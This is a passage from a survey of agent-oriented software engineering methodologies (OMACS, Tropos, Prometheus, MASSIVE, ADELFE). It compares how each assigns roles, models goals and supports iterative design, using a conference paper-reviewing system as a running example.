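The score for giving agent $a$ the role $r$ in order to achieve goal $g$ is then

$$potential(a,r,g) = achieves(r,g) \times capable(a,r)$$

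An organisation's default score is the sum of *potential* over all its current assignments. The best organisation is the permitted set of assignments with the highest score.

DeLoach (2009), in *OMACS a Framework for Adaptive, Complex Systems*, applies this to robots that search an area for weapons. The role of chemical detector requires six capabilities. One robot has all six at quality 1 and scores 1. Another is the same except for a chemical sensor of quality 0.5, and it scores $(5 \times 1 + 0.5)/6 \approx 0.917$, so the system gives the job to the first. Because the default formula is an average, a robot with a nearly useless sensor of quality 0.01 would still score 0.835. To prevent this, a designer has to write a different formula for the role, for example one with a minimum quality.

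The total matters when agents compete for work. Suppose two agents review for a conference that has one paper on logic and one on robotics, with a reviewing role for each subject. Each role requires communication and knowledge of its subject, and both agents have communication at quality 1. Each role achieves its goal with a value of 1, and each agent may take one paper.

| Agent | Knowledge of logic | Knowledge of robotics | Score as logic reviewer | Score as robotics reviewer |
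|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.9 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.90 | 0.60 |

If A takes the logic paper and B the robotics paper, the total is 1.60. If they swap papers, the total is 1.85, so the system gives the logic paper to B, although A knows more about logic.

Finding the best total by brute force is hopeless at any realistic size. With no restrictions, the number of possible organisations is on the order of $2^{A \times G \times R}$ for $A$ agents, $G$ goals and $R$ roles. OMACS allows only one agent per goal, so 200 papers with three reviews each make 600 goals, and 110 reviewers with a single role give $2^{66{,}000}$ possibilities. Rules help a great deal. DeLoach and colleagues calculate that four agents with five roles and three goals have more than $10^{18}$ possible assignments, but only 50,625 if each agent may play one role at a time. In practice they use quicker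 algorithms that settle for a good organisation, or ones written for the application. (Assigning papers by total score with a limit per reviewer is a standard matching problem, and fast exact methods for it exist.)

### Reorganising at run time

The system recalculates its assignments when its goals change or when an agent leaves, fails or gains an ability. In DeLoach's scenario, five robots elect one robot as central decision maker, and it gives each robot an area to search. When one robot's sonar fails, that robot reports that it can no longer achieve its goal, and the decision maker gives its area to another robot, which then has two.

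DeLoach and colleagues built a simulated battlefield information system on the same model. It located a tank, a truck and a launcher using three ground sensors. When one sensor failed, the system replaced it with an airborne sensor, changed the agent that merged the data, and found the same three vehicles. The commander then asked for answers within eight minutes. The airborne sensor needed fifteen, so the system switched to another ground sensor and met the deadline, but no longer located the tank. Nobody had programmed these configurations in advance, which is a gain over MaSE, but the quality of the new organisation depended on the constraints the commander had set.

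The battlefield system reorganises by calculation. Only one agent, the Organization Master, holds the complete model, and it computes the assignments and sends them out. DeLoach and colleagues point out that designers could spread the computation over several agents. Even then, the result would not be emergent, because the agents would be working out an organisation from an explicit model of it. The model also limits what can change. So far the system alters only which agent does what, and the designer still sets the goals and roles.

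Some control remains local, because agents choose how to play their roles and report the events that determine when the organisation changes and which goals it has. For example, a robot that finds a suspicious object triggers new goals for the whole team. The team's behaviour over time therefore depends on what its members come across, but the calculation determines the division of work at each point.

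DeLoach prefers to limit emergence, writing that "emergent behavior is often detrimental as opposed to being useful". Designers can restrict reorganisation with law policies, which the system must never break, and guidance policies, which it may break only if it cannot otherwise achieve its goals. In one of DeLoach's examples, 600 reviews are needed, but a limit of five per agent means that 110 reviewers can complete only 550. If the limit were a law policy, 50 reviews would have no reviewer, whereas a guidance policy would let the system give some reviewers a sixth paper. In tests on two systems, guidance policies kept the flexibility of having no policies and performed as well as law policies.

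The drawback of central control is that agents have to accept the goals and roles they receive, so a reviewer agent could not refuse a paper. The agent also has to report its capabilities truthfully. If its owner wanted less work, it could understate its knowledge of every subject, and the calculation would not select it.

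## Stakeholders' goals and dependencies: Tropos

Developers who use Tropos start by identifying the project's stakeholders, what each one wants and whom each one relies on, before they specify any software. They add the system to the model later, as another party that others rely on. The stakeholders' goals can include a reviewer's wish for less work, which the goal hierarchy in MaSE leaves out because it lists only the system's own goals.

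Tropos takes its approach from i* (pronounced "i star"), a modelling framework by Eric Yu. Yu (1997), in *Towards Modelling and Reasoning Support for Early-Phase Requirements Engineering*, argues that engineers usually write down what a system should do, but that the reasons for wanting it can matter just as much to its success. Suppose a conference chair asks for software that sends reminders to late reviewers, because the conference programme has to be ready on a fixed date. A developer who knows this reason might suggest moving late papers to other reviewers instead. According to the University of Toronto, a version of i* has since become part of an international standard for writing requirements.

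In *Tropos*, Bresciani, Perini and colleagues (2004) extend the approach to the rest of development, through to the code, using the same few concepts throughout. Goals appear both in the first diagrams of what people want and in the finished BDI agents. They argue that with object-oriented methods, a developer has to translate goals into classes and methods, then reintroduce the goals when programming the agents.

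### Actors, goals and dependencies

| Term | Meaning | Example from the conference |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | a person, organisation or program that has goals, or a role or position that one of these can hold | the chair, an author, a reviewer, the reviewing system |
| Goal, or hard goal | something an actor wants, with a clear test of success | every paper has three reviews |
| Softgoal | something an actor wants, without a clear test | reviews are fair |
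| Plan | a way of doing something | match papers to reviewers by keyword |
| Resource | a physical thing or a piece of information | a completed review form |
| Dependency | one actor's reliance on another for a goal, a plan or a resource | the chair relies on a reviewer for a completed form |

"Actor" is a wider term than "agent", since it covers people and institutions as well as programs. An actor can fully satisfy a hard goal but can only meet a softgoal well enough, which the literature calls "satisficing". Developers mostly use softgoals for qualities such as ease of use.

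A dependency lets an actor achieve something it could not achieve alone, or not as well, but it also makes the actor vulnerable. A diagram of the chair's dependencies would show the developer that the chair has no one else to rely on if reviewers drop out.

### From a province's goals to running agents

Bresciani and colleagues explain the five phases of Tropos with a simplified part of a real project for the government of Trentino, a province in northern Italy. The project was a website, the eCulture system, where people could find information about museums, exhibitions and events.

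In the first phase, early requirements, the analysts identify four actors. The provincial government wants to increase internet use, museums want to provide cultural services, citizens want cultural information, and visitors want to enjoy their stay, which is a softgoal. Citizens also depend on the government to spend their taxes well, another softgoal. The analysts then break down each goal from its actor's point of view. A citizen can get cultural information by visiting museums or using websites. Using a website requires an internet connection and a usable eCulture system, and citizens depend on the government for both. The government therefore has two reasons to build the system, its own goal of increasing internet use and the goal it has taken on from citizens.

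In the late requirements phase, the system becomes an actor. The government delegates to it the goal of providing cultural services, along with softgoals such as usability and flexibility. The analysts divide the services into information, reservations, educational material and virtual visits, such as a tour of Rome in Caesar's time. The system also depends on other actors. For example, it needs museums to describe their collections and citizens to submit a form giving the subject of a search.

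Architectural design has three steps. The developers first split the system into smaller actors, such as an Info Broker and a Reservation Broker, and give each some of the goals. They then use each actor's dependencies to identify the capabilities it needs. The Area Classifier, which works out the subject of a search, depends on the citizen's form, so it needs the capability to get that form. In the part of the system that handles searches by subject, seven actors have 28 capabilities. Finally, the developers distribute these capabilities among eight types of agent. These types do not match the seven actors one to one. The Query Handler, for example, combines ten capabilities from three actors. Bresciani and colleagues acknowledge that this last step depends on the designer's judgement.

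Castro, Kolp and Mylopoulos, who published a version of Tropos in 2002, pay more attention to overall structure. They compare ready-made structures from organisation theory, such as the joint venture, by their likely effect on softgoals like security and availability.

In detailed design, the developers diagram the steps of each capability and plan, and the messages between agents. When a citizen asks for information, the User Interface Agent requests the details of the search. It then asks a directory agent which agent can help, and receives the address of the Query Handler, which carries out the search. The developers implement the system in JACK, a BDI agent platform whose agents, capabilities, beliefs, events and plans correspond closely to the items in the design. Programmers can therefore trace the Query Handler back to the citizen's goal of getting cultural information.

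Bresciani and colleagues report no trial of the finished website, so their example is evidence only that developers can carry out the steps. They also accept that Tropos does not suit every project, such as a compiler, which has no identifiable stakeholders. The 2004 version did not support agents that need advanced reasoning about plans, goals or negotiations, so it would have been little help with reviewer agents that bargain over papers.

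### Where each goal ends up

In the requirements phases, the developer treats every goal in one of five ways:

- break it into subgoals
- leave it with the actor who has it and choose a plan for it
- delegate it to another actor
- create a new actor to take it on
- mark it as one that nobody can satisfy

The work is complete when the actors are satisfied with how their goals have been handled. Software engineers do all of this at design time, and every remaining goal belongs to some actor. As in MaSE, they would assign a goal like "every paper has three reviews" to the reviewing system and then to one of its parts.

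Softgoals allow a little more freedom. A developer could record that the chair wants work spread evenly, without giving any agent a procedure for doing this, and then ask which design would best support that goal.

### Fair reviews against fast reviews

To compare designs, the developer links the goals to each other. In an AND decomposition, an actor must achieve all the subgoals to achieve the goal, and in an OR decomposition any one of them is enough. Means-end analysis links a goal to a plan, a resource or another goal that is a means of achieving it. A contribution link shows how one goal affects another. The sign $++$ means that the first goal is enough to satisfy the second, $+$ means that it helps, $-$ means that it hinders, and $--$ means that it is enough to rule the second out.

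For the conference, a small model might look like this:

- Papers reviewed (AND)
  - Conflicts of interest checked
  - Reviewers found (OR)
    - First volunteers taken
    - Papers matched to experts
  - Reviews collected

The two softgoals are fair reviews and fast reviews. Checking conflicts contributes $+$ to fairness. Taking the first volunteers contributes $+$ to speed but $-$ to fairness, because some people volunteer in order to help or harm a particular paper. Matching papers to experts contributes $+$ to fairness and $-$ to speed, because experts are busy.

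Giorgini, Mylopoulos and colleagues (2002), in *Reasoning with Goal Models*, worked out how to calculate the consequences of a choice. Each goal $G$ gets two labels, $Sat(G)$ for the evidence that it is satisfied and $Den(G)$ for the evidence that it is denied. Each label is full ($F$), partial ($P$) or none ($N$), with $F > P > N$. The two labels are separate because there can be evidence on both sides. The rules for a target goal $H$ are:

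| Link to $H$ | $Sat(H)$ | $Den(H)$ |
|---|---|---|
| AND, from $G_1$ and $G_2$ | $\min(Sat(G_1), Sat(G_2))$ | $\max(Den(G_1), Den(G_2))$ |
| OR, from $G_1$ and $G_2$ | $\max(Sat(G_1), Sat(G_2))$ | $\min(Den(G_1), Den(G_2))$ |
| $++$, from $G$ | $Sat(G)$ | $N$ |
| $+$, from $G$ | $\min(Sat(G), P)$ | $N$ |
| $-$, from $G$ | $N$ | $\min(Sat(G), P)$ |
| $--$, from $G$ | $N$ | $Sat(G)$ |

The last four rows are for links that carry only satisfaction. Giorgini and colleagues also define links that carry denial, but these do not always make sense. In their fictitious model of the car industry, Toyota loses sales if General Motors gains them, but if General Motors gains none, nothing follows about Toyota's sales.

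The developer labels the goals at the bottom of the model, and the algorithm applies the rules to every goal, again and again, until no label changes. If several links lead to the same goal, it keeps the highest value of each label. For the conference, the developer would give $Sat = F$ to checking conflicts, to collecting reviews and to one of the two ways of finding reviewers. The results are:

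| Goal | First volunteers taken | Papers matched to experts |
|---|---|---|
| Papers reviewed | $Sat = F$, $Den = N$ | $Sat = F$, $Den = N$ |
| Fair reviews | $Sat = P$, $Den = P$ | $Sat = P$, $Den = N$ |
| Fast reviews | $Sat = P$, $Den = N$ | $Sat = N$, $Den = P$ |

The papers get reviewed whether the chair uses volunteers or experts. With volunteers, there is evidence both for and against fairness, which Giorgini and colleagues call a weak conflict. Using experts gives only evidence for fairness, but the reviews take longer. The chair still has to choose, and the labels are too coarse to help much more. Two links support fairness with experts and one with volunteers, yet its $Sat$ label is "partial" in both cases, and a delay of a day would get the same label as a delay of a month. Giorgini and colleagues also offer a numerical version based on probabilities, for which the developer has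 to supply the numbers.

They prove that the algorithm finds exactly the labels that follow from their axioms, and that it stops after at most $6n+1$ rounds for $n$ goals. The limit for the eight goals here is 49 rounds, but the calculation takes three, the last of which only confirms that nothing has changed. Giorgini, Mylopoulos and Sebastiani (2005), in *Goal-oriented Requirements Analysis and Reasoning in the Tropos Methodology*, brought this reasoning into Tropos with a software tool that can also reason backward, from the results the developer wants to the choices that would produce them. Nguyen (2017), in *Efficient Reasoning with Constrained Goal Models*, found that existing techniques still could not express some complex real problems or could not handle their size, and turned to general-purpose solvers.

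The proofs guarantee the calculation, but the links are the developer's judgements. Suppose the developer added a third way of finding reviewers, in which the reviewers' agents bargain over papers, and wanted to know whether it would spread the work evenly. The answer would depend on whether the developer had drawn a $+$ or a $-$ link from bargaining to an even load, and to know which to draw, the developer would already have to know how the bargaining turns out.

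### Goals that remain at run time

Tropos4AS extends Tropos to self-adaptive systems, which adjust to changes in their surroundings while they run. *Automated Mapping from Goal Models to Self-Adaptive Systems* (Morandini, Penserini and Perini, 2008) presented a tool that generates agent code from goal models. In the full method, set out in Morandini's doctoral thesis, the running BDI agents keep a representation of the high-level requirements, and formal rules define when a goal in the model counts as satisfied. The developer includes several ways of reaching the same goal.

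At the conference, an agent might begin by matching papers to experts. If ten experts dropped out, that subgoal would fail, but the agent would still have the parent goal, "reviewers found", and could turn to volunteers. The designer must include the volunteer option in advance, because the agent can only choose among the alternatives in its model. O-MaSE systems adapt by reassigning jobs among agents, whereas a Tropos4AS agent changes how it pursues its own goals.

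Since the agent explicitly represents the goal it is pursuing, reaching that goal is not emergent behaviour. Many such agents together could still produce something unplanned. For instance, they could all turn to the same few volunteers at once, and no agent's goal model would describe the resulting overload. Morandini, Penserini and colleagues (2017), in *Engineering requirements for adaptive systems*, recommend running prototypes generated from the model to check and refine the requirements, which could reveal such an overload.

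Morandini tested the framework on research case studies and in an experiment with human subjects. The experiment measured how usable and understandable the modelling concepts were, not how well the finished systems adapt.

### Values and harms

Tropos analysts ask what each actor wants, which is different from asking what could hurt someone. Detweiler, Hindriks and Jonker (2011), in *Principles for Value-Sensitive Agent-Oriented Software Engineering*, use Facebook to illustrate the danger of overlooking the second question. In 2009 its designers, who valued openness, stopped users from choosing who could see their friend lists. Many users valued privacy and control over their own information, and the conflict came to light only after the change took effect.

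To see whether Tropos could catch such conflicts earlier, Detweiler and colleagues designed a conference system with it. They first interviewed authors, reviewers, chairs and other groups about possible harms and benefits, and traced each of these to a value. Authors disliked anonymous reviewing because they could not judge a reviewer's expertise. Reviewers liked it because it left them free to be critical. Detweiler and colleagues identified the underlying values as transparency for the authors and privacy for the reviewers. (Most of the people they interviewed had held several of these positions, so it is hard to tell which position a value came from.)

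Detweiler and colleagues then tried to enter the values into Tropos as softgoals and found three faults, one of which is that Tropos covers only stakeholders who will use the system, leaving out the general public and the designers themselves. This is too strong for the Trentino example, where the government is a stakeholder because it pays for the system, and citizens care about their taxes whether or not they use the website. Detweiler and colleagues also think the method would be easy to adapt. But nothing in Tropos prompts the analyst to look for people who want nothing from the system and may still be harmed by it.

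They also object that a developer cannot show two values in direct conflict, because Tropos allows only one link between a pair of softgoals. The goal models of Giorgini and colleagues avoid this limit, at least in the calculations, because they allow cycles. A developer can draw a negative link from transparency to privacy and another one back.

Detweiler and colleagues mainly object that a value loses its moral force when it is modelled as a softgoal. Missing a goal is not wrong in itself, but people do regard violating a value as wrong. In the conference model, for example, taking volunteers puts the label $Den = P$ on fair reviews, and matching papers to experts puts the same label on fast reviews, though an author would call an unfair review an injustice and a slow one a nuisance. They propose making values a separate element of the model, linked to the people who hold them, the goals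 that follow from them and the values they conflict with.

*Value Engineering for Autonomous Agents*, a position paper on building ethical principles into software, takes the opposite approach to that of Detweiler and colleagues, though not in reply to them. It proposes giving agents values in the form of goals, on the grounds that goals give values their meaning. This makes sense for the programmer, since an agent cannot act on "fairness" until someone turns it into a condition the agent can check, such as that no reviewer judges a co-author's paper. A developer could also record fairness as a value and derive the conflict check from it as a goal. The separate record would be useful if someone later proposed dropping the check to save time.

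## Iterative design: Prometheus and MASSIVE

A developer who cannot predict how bargaining reviewers will behave can still build the system, watch it run and change it. In *On Engineering and Emergence* (2006), Jochen Fromm remarked that Prometheus and MASSIVE were almost the only agent methodologies to mention iteration. Whether he was right depends on what "iteration" means, because developers use the word for different practices.

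### Rework, staged growth and rule tuning

- Rework means going back to an earlier model and correcting it. For example, a developer who is writing a reviewer agent's plans may notice that no role has the job of chasing late reviews, and add it to the analysis.
- Staged growth means building a working part of the system first and adding to it. The first version might only take in papers and assign them, and the next might send reminders.
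- Rule tuning means running the agents, watching what the whole system does, and changing the rules of individual agents in response.

Rework, staged growth and rule tuning differ in how the developer learns what to change. A careful reader of the design documents could find most of the faults that lead to rework. In staged growth, the developer knows from the start which parts are missing. Rule tuning addresses faults that appear only when the agents interact.

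Suppose that four papers need two reviews each, and that four reviewer agents, A to D, can take two papers each, which is exactly enough. D may not review paper 4, because a close colleague wrote it. The agents choose in turn, and each takes the first two papers that still need a review and that it may review. A and B both take papers 1 and 2, and C takes papers 3 and 4. D can take only paper 3, so paper 4 ends up with one review while D has a free place.

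Every agent has followed its rule, respected its limit and avoided conflicts of interest. The developer now adds a local rule that an agent that cannot fill a free place asks another agent for a paper, and the other agent replaces it with one that still needs a review. D gets paper 1 from A, A takes paper 4, and all eight reviews have a reviewer. A developer could work this out by hand for four agents, but with 110 reviewers and 200 papers the only practical way to find such a fault is to run the system. The new rule may also cause new faults, so the developer has to run the system again.

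The definitions in *Process Models for Agent-Based Development*, by Cernuzzi, Cossentino and Zambonelli, mostly concern staged growth. In an incremental process, developers postpone parts of some stages so that users get some useful functions early. In the wider family of evolutionary processes, developers go through all the phases quickly, several times, and use the reaction to each version to decide whether to add parts or improve existing ones. Cernuzzi and colleagues think an evolutionary process would suit a web portal whose agents improve gradually, but not, on its own, a system that performs critical tasks. They also expect testers of multi-agent systems to run simulations to examine emergent behaviour. Rule tuning would begin with the results.

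### Specifying a system in Prometheus

Padgham and Winikoff designed Prometheus for BDI platforms and for industry software developers with little experience of agents. It has three phases: system specification, architectural design and detailed design.

In system specification, the developer breaks the system's goals into subgoals and groups related goals into functionalities, which are behaviours the system must have. The developer also lists percepts and actions. Percepts are information from outside the system, such as a new paper or a completed review form. Actions are what the system does to its surroundings, such as emailing a human reviewer.

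Scenarios tie these lists together. Each is a sequence of steps, and a step can be a goal, a percept, an action or another scenario. For a reviewer who drops out, the developer might write:

1. Percept: a human reviewer withdraws.
2. Goal: identify the papers that this reviewer had.
3. Goal: find a replacement for each paper.
4. Action: email the replacements.
5. Percept: a replacement accepts or refuses.

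If no functionality includes the goal in step 3, the developer has found a gap and goes back to fill it. The developer can do this rework before anyone has written code. The scenario would not show that the same few people receive all the replacement requests, because it follows one withdrawal at a time.

### Grouping functionalities into agents

Architectural design starts with deciding which types of agent to have. Designers using Gaia group roles into agents mostly by judgement, while Prometheus provides two diagrams to support the equivalent decision.

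The first is a data coupling diagram, which links each functionality to the data it reads or writes. For the conference, it would contain the following links:

| Functionality | Papers | Profiles | Conflicts | Assignments | Reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paper intake | writes | | | | |
| Profile keeping | | writes | | | |
| Conflict checking | reads | reads | writes | | |
| Assignment | reads | reads | reads | writes | |
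| Reminding | | | | reads | reads |
| Review collection | | | | reads | writes |
| Ranking | | | | | reads |

"Profiles" are the reviewers' subjects, colleagues and remaining capacity. The developer looks for groups of functionalities that use the same data. The first four functionalities deal with papers, profiles or conflicts, and the last three deal with reviews, which suggests two agent types, an Allocator and a Review Manager.

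The other diagram is an agent acquaintance diagram, which links the agent types that interact. It resembles Gaia's acquaintance model, but Prometheus developers use it to compare groupings. Fewer links are better because a change to one agent type then affects fewer others.

| Grouping | Types of agent | Links between types |
|---|---|---|
| One type for each functionality | 7 | 9 |
| Allocator and Review Manager | 2 | 1 |
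| Allocator, Review Manager and Reviewer | 3 | 3 |

In the last grouping, each human reviewer has an agent that keeps the reviewer's profile and checks for conflicts, as in the reviewing example. Reminders and reviews pass through this agent, so it interacts with both of the other agent types.

Counting links alone would always favour a single agent, which has none. The developer therefore also asks whether each agent's functionalities belong together. One test is whether the agent has a natural name without "and". "Allocator" passes, but a single agent for everything would be the "intake, assignment, reminder and ranking agent". There may be other reasons to keep functionalities apart. For example, reviewers might not want a central program to store a list of the people they are close to, which would justify the three-type design despite its extra links.

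These criteria discourage designs with emergent behaviour. If functionalities that share data go into one agent, that agent has access to the whole assignment, and the developer's obvious next step is to give it a procedure for computing a good assignment. In a design where reviewers bargain, the information is spread among 110 agents, and any two of them may need to communicate. This adds only one link to the acquaintance diagram, from the Reviewer type to itself, but that link represents up to 5,995 pairs of agents. A Prometheus developer can choose this design, but it goes against the advice to keep coupling low.

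Once the agent types are settled, the developer draws a system overview diagram showing the agents, the messages between them, their percepts and actions, and any shared data. The developer then expands interaction diagrams based on the scenarios into protocols that also cover alternatives, such as a refusal.

### Inside a reviewer agent

In detailed design, the developer divides each agent into capabilities, which are modules that contain plans, events and data and can contain smaller capabilities. The functionalities from the first phase often provide the first set. A reviewer agent could have one capability for keeping its profile and another for handling requests. When a request to review arrives, it is an event that triggers one of the plans in the second capability:

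| Plan | Condition | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|
| Decline | there is a conflict of interest | refuses and gives no reason |
| Accept | no conflict, and a free place | accepts and adds the paper to its workload |
| Offer an exchange | no conflict, and no free place | offers to take the paper if another reviewer takes one of its own |

The developer fills in a form, called a descriptor, for every capability, plan, event and piece of data, and checks that some plan applies in every situation. The three plans above do not cover every situation, because each applies only if the agent knows whether there is a conflict. If the conference hides authors' names from reviewers, the agent may not know, so no plan applies and the Allocator never gets an answer. A fourth plan, which asks the chair's agent to check, covers this case.

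A check like this covers one agent and one event, so it cannot show whether 110 agents all using the exchange plan will settle on an assignment or keep exchanging papers until the deadline.

### Tools and the order of work

Developers can draw the diagrams and fill in the descriptors with the Prometheus Design Tool, which checks them against each other. For example, if the system overview shows a reviewer agent sending an offer of exchange, some plan inside the agent has to send it. The JACK Development Environment supports coding. For testing, David Poutakidis, Padgham and Winikoff devised a debugger in 2002 that monitors the messages between running agents and reports any that break the design's protocols. Because it detects only departures from the design, it reports nothing if every agent follows its protocol and forty papers still have no reviewer.

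Cernuzzi and colleagues classify Prometheus as "waterfall-like" because its phases run in sequence and the only feedback they found between phases was the cross-check between the system overview and the agents' own diagrams. However, they list five waterfall-like methodologies and call the first three clear cases and the last three borderline, so Prometheus, which is third, falls in both groups. *Qualitative Comparison of Agent-oriented Software Engineering Processes*, which accompanies PosoMAS, a later process for building agent systems, rates Prometheus as iterative across all phases.

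The two ratings are compatible if one describes the order in which Padgham and Winikoff present the steps and the other describes what developers may do. Prometheus supports rework, since developers can return to an earlier diagram whenever a later one exposes a fault, and the cross-checks help them find such faults. It has no procedure for choosing which part of the system to build first or for changing local rules after a trial run. Cernuzzi and colleagues add that Prometheus would be easier than Gaia to fit into an evolutionary process because it covers more phases, including coding and testing.

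### An irrigation system

Engineers have applied Prometheus mainly where software controls equipment. *Evaluating the Prometheus methodology through a case study* (Fletcher, 2007) examines its usefulness for factory control systems in which agents manage the machinery and new products can arrive at any time. *Smart and Efficient IoT-Based Irrigation System Design* (Ahmadi Pargo, Akbarpour Shirazi and Fadai, 2025) uses it for a system of sensors, a central agent and irrigation nodes that waters fields in dry regions.

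The goal is to keep soil moisture within a range. Above the upper limit, water sinks below the roots and is wasted, and below the lower limit the roots cannot take it up. Ahmadi Pargo and colleagues followed the phases of Prometheus to specify the system's scenarios and goals, its agent types and their relations, and the agents' exact behaviour. They also modelled the soil as a store of water that irrigation fills and that plants and evaporation drain. The two models had to run together because the agents both respond to the soil and change it.

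They then tested the design in simulation, varying 13 factors, including soil properties, at two levels each. Testing every combination would have taken 8,192 runs, so they used a standard statistical method that needs only 256. The system delivered close to the optimal amount of water in every run. Finally, they fitted a mathematical surface to the simulation results and used it to choose values for the system's adjustable parameters that would reduce the equipment's running time and energy use.

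This last step is a simple form of rule tuning. Ahmadi Pargo and colleagues measured how long the whole system ran and adjusted the agents' settings in response. Prometheus supplied the design they tuned, but the simulation and the statistics came from elsewhere. The tuning was easier than it would be for bargaining reviewers because the result was a single number, a few adjustable settings affected it, and each run needed only computer time. All the tests were simulated, so the good results depend on the accuracy of the soil model.

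### MASSIVE's seven views

MASSIVE stands for "Multi-Agent SystemS Iterative View Engineering". Lind (2001), in *Iterative Software Engineering for Multiagent Systems*, presents it in full for professional software engineers. A view is a description of the whole system that concentrates on one aspect and leaves the others out, much as an architect draws the wiring and the plumbing of the same house on separate plans. Cernuzzi and colleagues list the same seven views as other surveys do. For the conference, they might cover the following:

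| View | What the developer describes | Example from the conference |
|---|---|---|
| Environment | the system's surroundings and how predictable they are | web forms, a fixed deadline, reviewers who may fall ill |
| Task | what the system has to do, whoever does it | find three reviewers for each paper |
| Role | tasks that belong together as one job | reviewer, allocator |
| Interaction | how agents cooperate and compete | bargaining over papers |
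| Society | the agents as an organised collection | committee members and outside referees |
| Architecture | the structure of the software, including the agents' internal design | one program for each reviewer |
| System | matters that affect the other views | error handling, the user interface |

The views overlap, so a change in one often requires a change in another. If the developer replaces central assignment with bargaining, the task view can stay as it is, but the role, interaction and society views have to change. Separating the views also lets the developer describe interaction and organisation without first deciding how a single agent works. In Prometheus, by contrast, the design leads towards BDI agents from the start.

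Lind also had a looser idea of what an agent is. In *Issues in Agent-oriented Software Engineering* (2001), he rejected two common definitions as too strict. One requires a program to have explicit beliefs, desires and intentions. The other, which resembles Wooldridge's definition of an "intelligent agent", considers only outward behaviour. A developer who followed Lind could count Steels's rock-collecting robots as agents, although they have no explicit goals and cannot send messages.

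In *Massive Views* (2001), the book's central chapter, Lind describes the features and design patterns listed in the views as reflecting his personal experience so far, and he encourages developers to add or remove aspects to suit their project.

### Round trips and repeated enhancement

The process that goes with the views combines two techniques from general software engineering. In round-trip engineering, developers alternate between building software from a specification and working backwards from the software to improve the specification. In iterative enhancement, they start with an incomplete model, divided into parts, and improve it over several cycles.

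Round-trip engineering keeps the design up to date when programmers tune rules in the code. Suppose a programmer spends two weeks on trial runs of the bargaining reviewers. By the end, the agents have a rule for exchanging papers, a limit on how often the same paper can change hands, and a separate rule for the last two days. If nobody adds these to the original interaction view, the next developer will work from a design that no longer matches the system. In a round trip, developers derive the new rules from the code and write them into the interaction view. They can then compare them with the other views and perhaps find that the rule for the last two days conflicts with a limit in the role view.

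Other agent methodologies long neglected this step. As late as 2015, Gómez-Sanz and Fuentes-Fernández found that even where tools generated code from a design, developers had hardly any support for bringing later code changes back into the design.

But reverse engineering can recover only what is in the code. An even spread of work that results from bargaining isn't written in any agent's program, so the recovered specification would omit it. The developer would have to observe it in a run and record it separately, for instance in the society view, along with the conditions in which it appeared. Otherwise someone might later remove the exchange rule, thinking it unnecessary, without knowing that the even spread depended on it.

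In iterative enhancement, which Victor Basili and Albert Turner described in 1975, developers first build a simple version of part of the system, keep a list of everything still missing, and work through the list one step at a time. For the conference, the first version could handle 20 papers on one subject with 11 reviewers. Later cycles would add the other subjects, the reminders and the ranking.

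This order of work suits software whose parts behave the same way after others are added, but systems with emergent behaviour may not have this property. Bargaining that spreads the work evenly among 11 reviewers who know each other's fields may fail among 110, where a reviewer with a paper to exchange has far more agents to ask. New functions can also disrupt the bargaining. For example, if reminders make human reviewers withdraw more often, the agents have to bargain again under time pressure. The developer therefore has to rerun and retune the whole system after each stage, even if the bargaining rules have not changed.

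### Learning from earlier projects

The third element of MASSIVE is the experience factory, another idea that Basili developed. It is a way to collect what a team learned in one project and pass it on to the next. In MASSIVE, developers add to the methodology by recording new features and patterns under the relevant views.

One appendix of Lind's book specifies the contract-net protocol, a common way for agents to share work. One agent announces a task, others bid for it, and the first awards it to the best bidder. Another appendix lists the basic problem-solving capabilities of the agents in an application called TCS (train coupling and sharing). The developer of a conference system could reuse the protocol to assign papers. The Allocator would announce each paper, reviewer agents would bid according to how well it matched their expertise, and the Allocator would assign it to the three best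 bidders.

If dull papers attracted no bids, the team could record the problem and whatever rule eventually fixed it, and the next year's team would start from there. Learning this way is slow, with one lesson per project, but it may be worthwhile for useful emergent behaviour, since designers like Steels found their local rules by ingenuity and trial. The record would help most when the next system closely resembles the last, and it would not tell a designer which rules produce a behaviour nobody has built before.

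Cernuzzi and colleagues praise MASSIVE as one of the few agent methodologies whose designer dealt with the process in detail. They say its phases include analysis, design, implementation, testing and deployment. They criticise it for not helping developers gather requirements and for not using AUML or another notation that agent developers already knew. Gómez-Sanz and Fuentes-Fernández took their list of established methodologies from a 2005 handbook of ten, which includes Prometheus but not MASSIVE. They count Prometheus among the three that stayed most active, with new contributions up to 2010.

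### Testing Fromm's remark

Fromm's remark is wrong as a statement about which methodologies mention iteration. Cernuzzi and colleagues classified twelve methodologies, five of them as evolutionary or incremental: MASSIVE, Tropos, INGENIAS, PASSI and OPM/MAS. A sixth, MAS-CommonKADS, uses a cyclical process for large projects, in which developers set objectives and then assess the risks in every cycle. The documents on Roadmap, an extension of Gaia, encourage developers to iterate but do not explain how. Cernuzzi and colleagues put Prometheus, one of Fromm's two exceptions, in the waterfall-like group.

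According to Cernuzzi and colleagues, MaSE's creators also intended it to be applied iteratively and incrementally, but presented it as a sequence of steps without describing what to repeat. ADELFE builds on the Rational Unified Process, which is iterative by design.

The remark makes more sense if iteration means rule tuning. Fromm compares the search for simple rules that produce a complex pattern to science in general, and so recommends that engineers follow the scientific method by proposing, testing and revising rules. By that standard, Prometheus offers little, as do most of the methodologies that mention iteration. The table shows what each of the six provides.

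| Methodology | Rework | Staged growth | Rule tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaia | no defined way back to an earlier phase | none | none |
| MaSE | intended, without guidance | intended, without guidance | none |
| Tropos | yes, in requirements, analysis and design | none, because the cycle leaves out implementation | only in Tropos4AS, where developers run prototypes to refine the requirements |
| Prometheus | yes, with cross-checks between diagrams | none | none, though developers can add simulation |
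| MASSIVE | yes, between views and from code back to design | yes, through iterative enhancement | a way to record changed rules, but not to choose them |
| ADELFE | yes, from the Rational Unified Process | yes, from the Rational Unified Process | prototypes during design, and corrections by the agents at run time |

In ADELFE, unlike the others, the agents do some of the adjusting themselves. Guidance from IRIT, the Toulouse computer science institute where ADELFE's developers work, tells designers to list, for each agent, every case in which it can recognise that it is doing the wrong thing, and then the actions that would correct the system's behaviour. In the example with four papers, one case would be "I have a free place and cannot fill it", and the action would be to ask for an exchange. A designer who had thought of this case beforehand would not have needed the trial run. But the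 guidance requires an exhaustive list, and with 110 agents, designers may discover the cases they missed only when the system runs.

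## What the comparative studies found

Researchers have compared agent methodologies since about 2001, mostly by reading the published descriptions and grading them against a list of features. They have learned a good deal about what each methodology contains but very little about the resulting systems. The studies therefore give a team choosing among the six methodologies little evidence about which one leads to a working system soonest or with the fewest faults.

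### The six methodologies side by side

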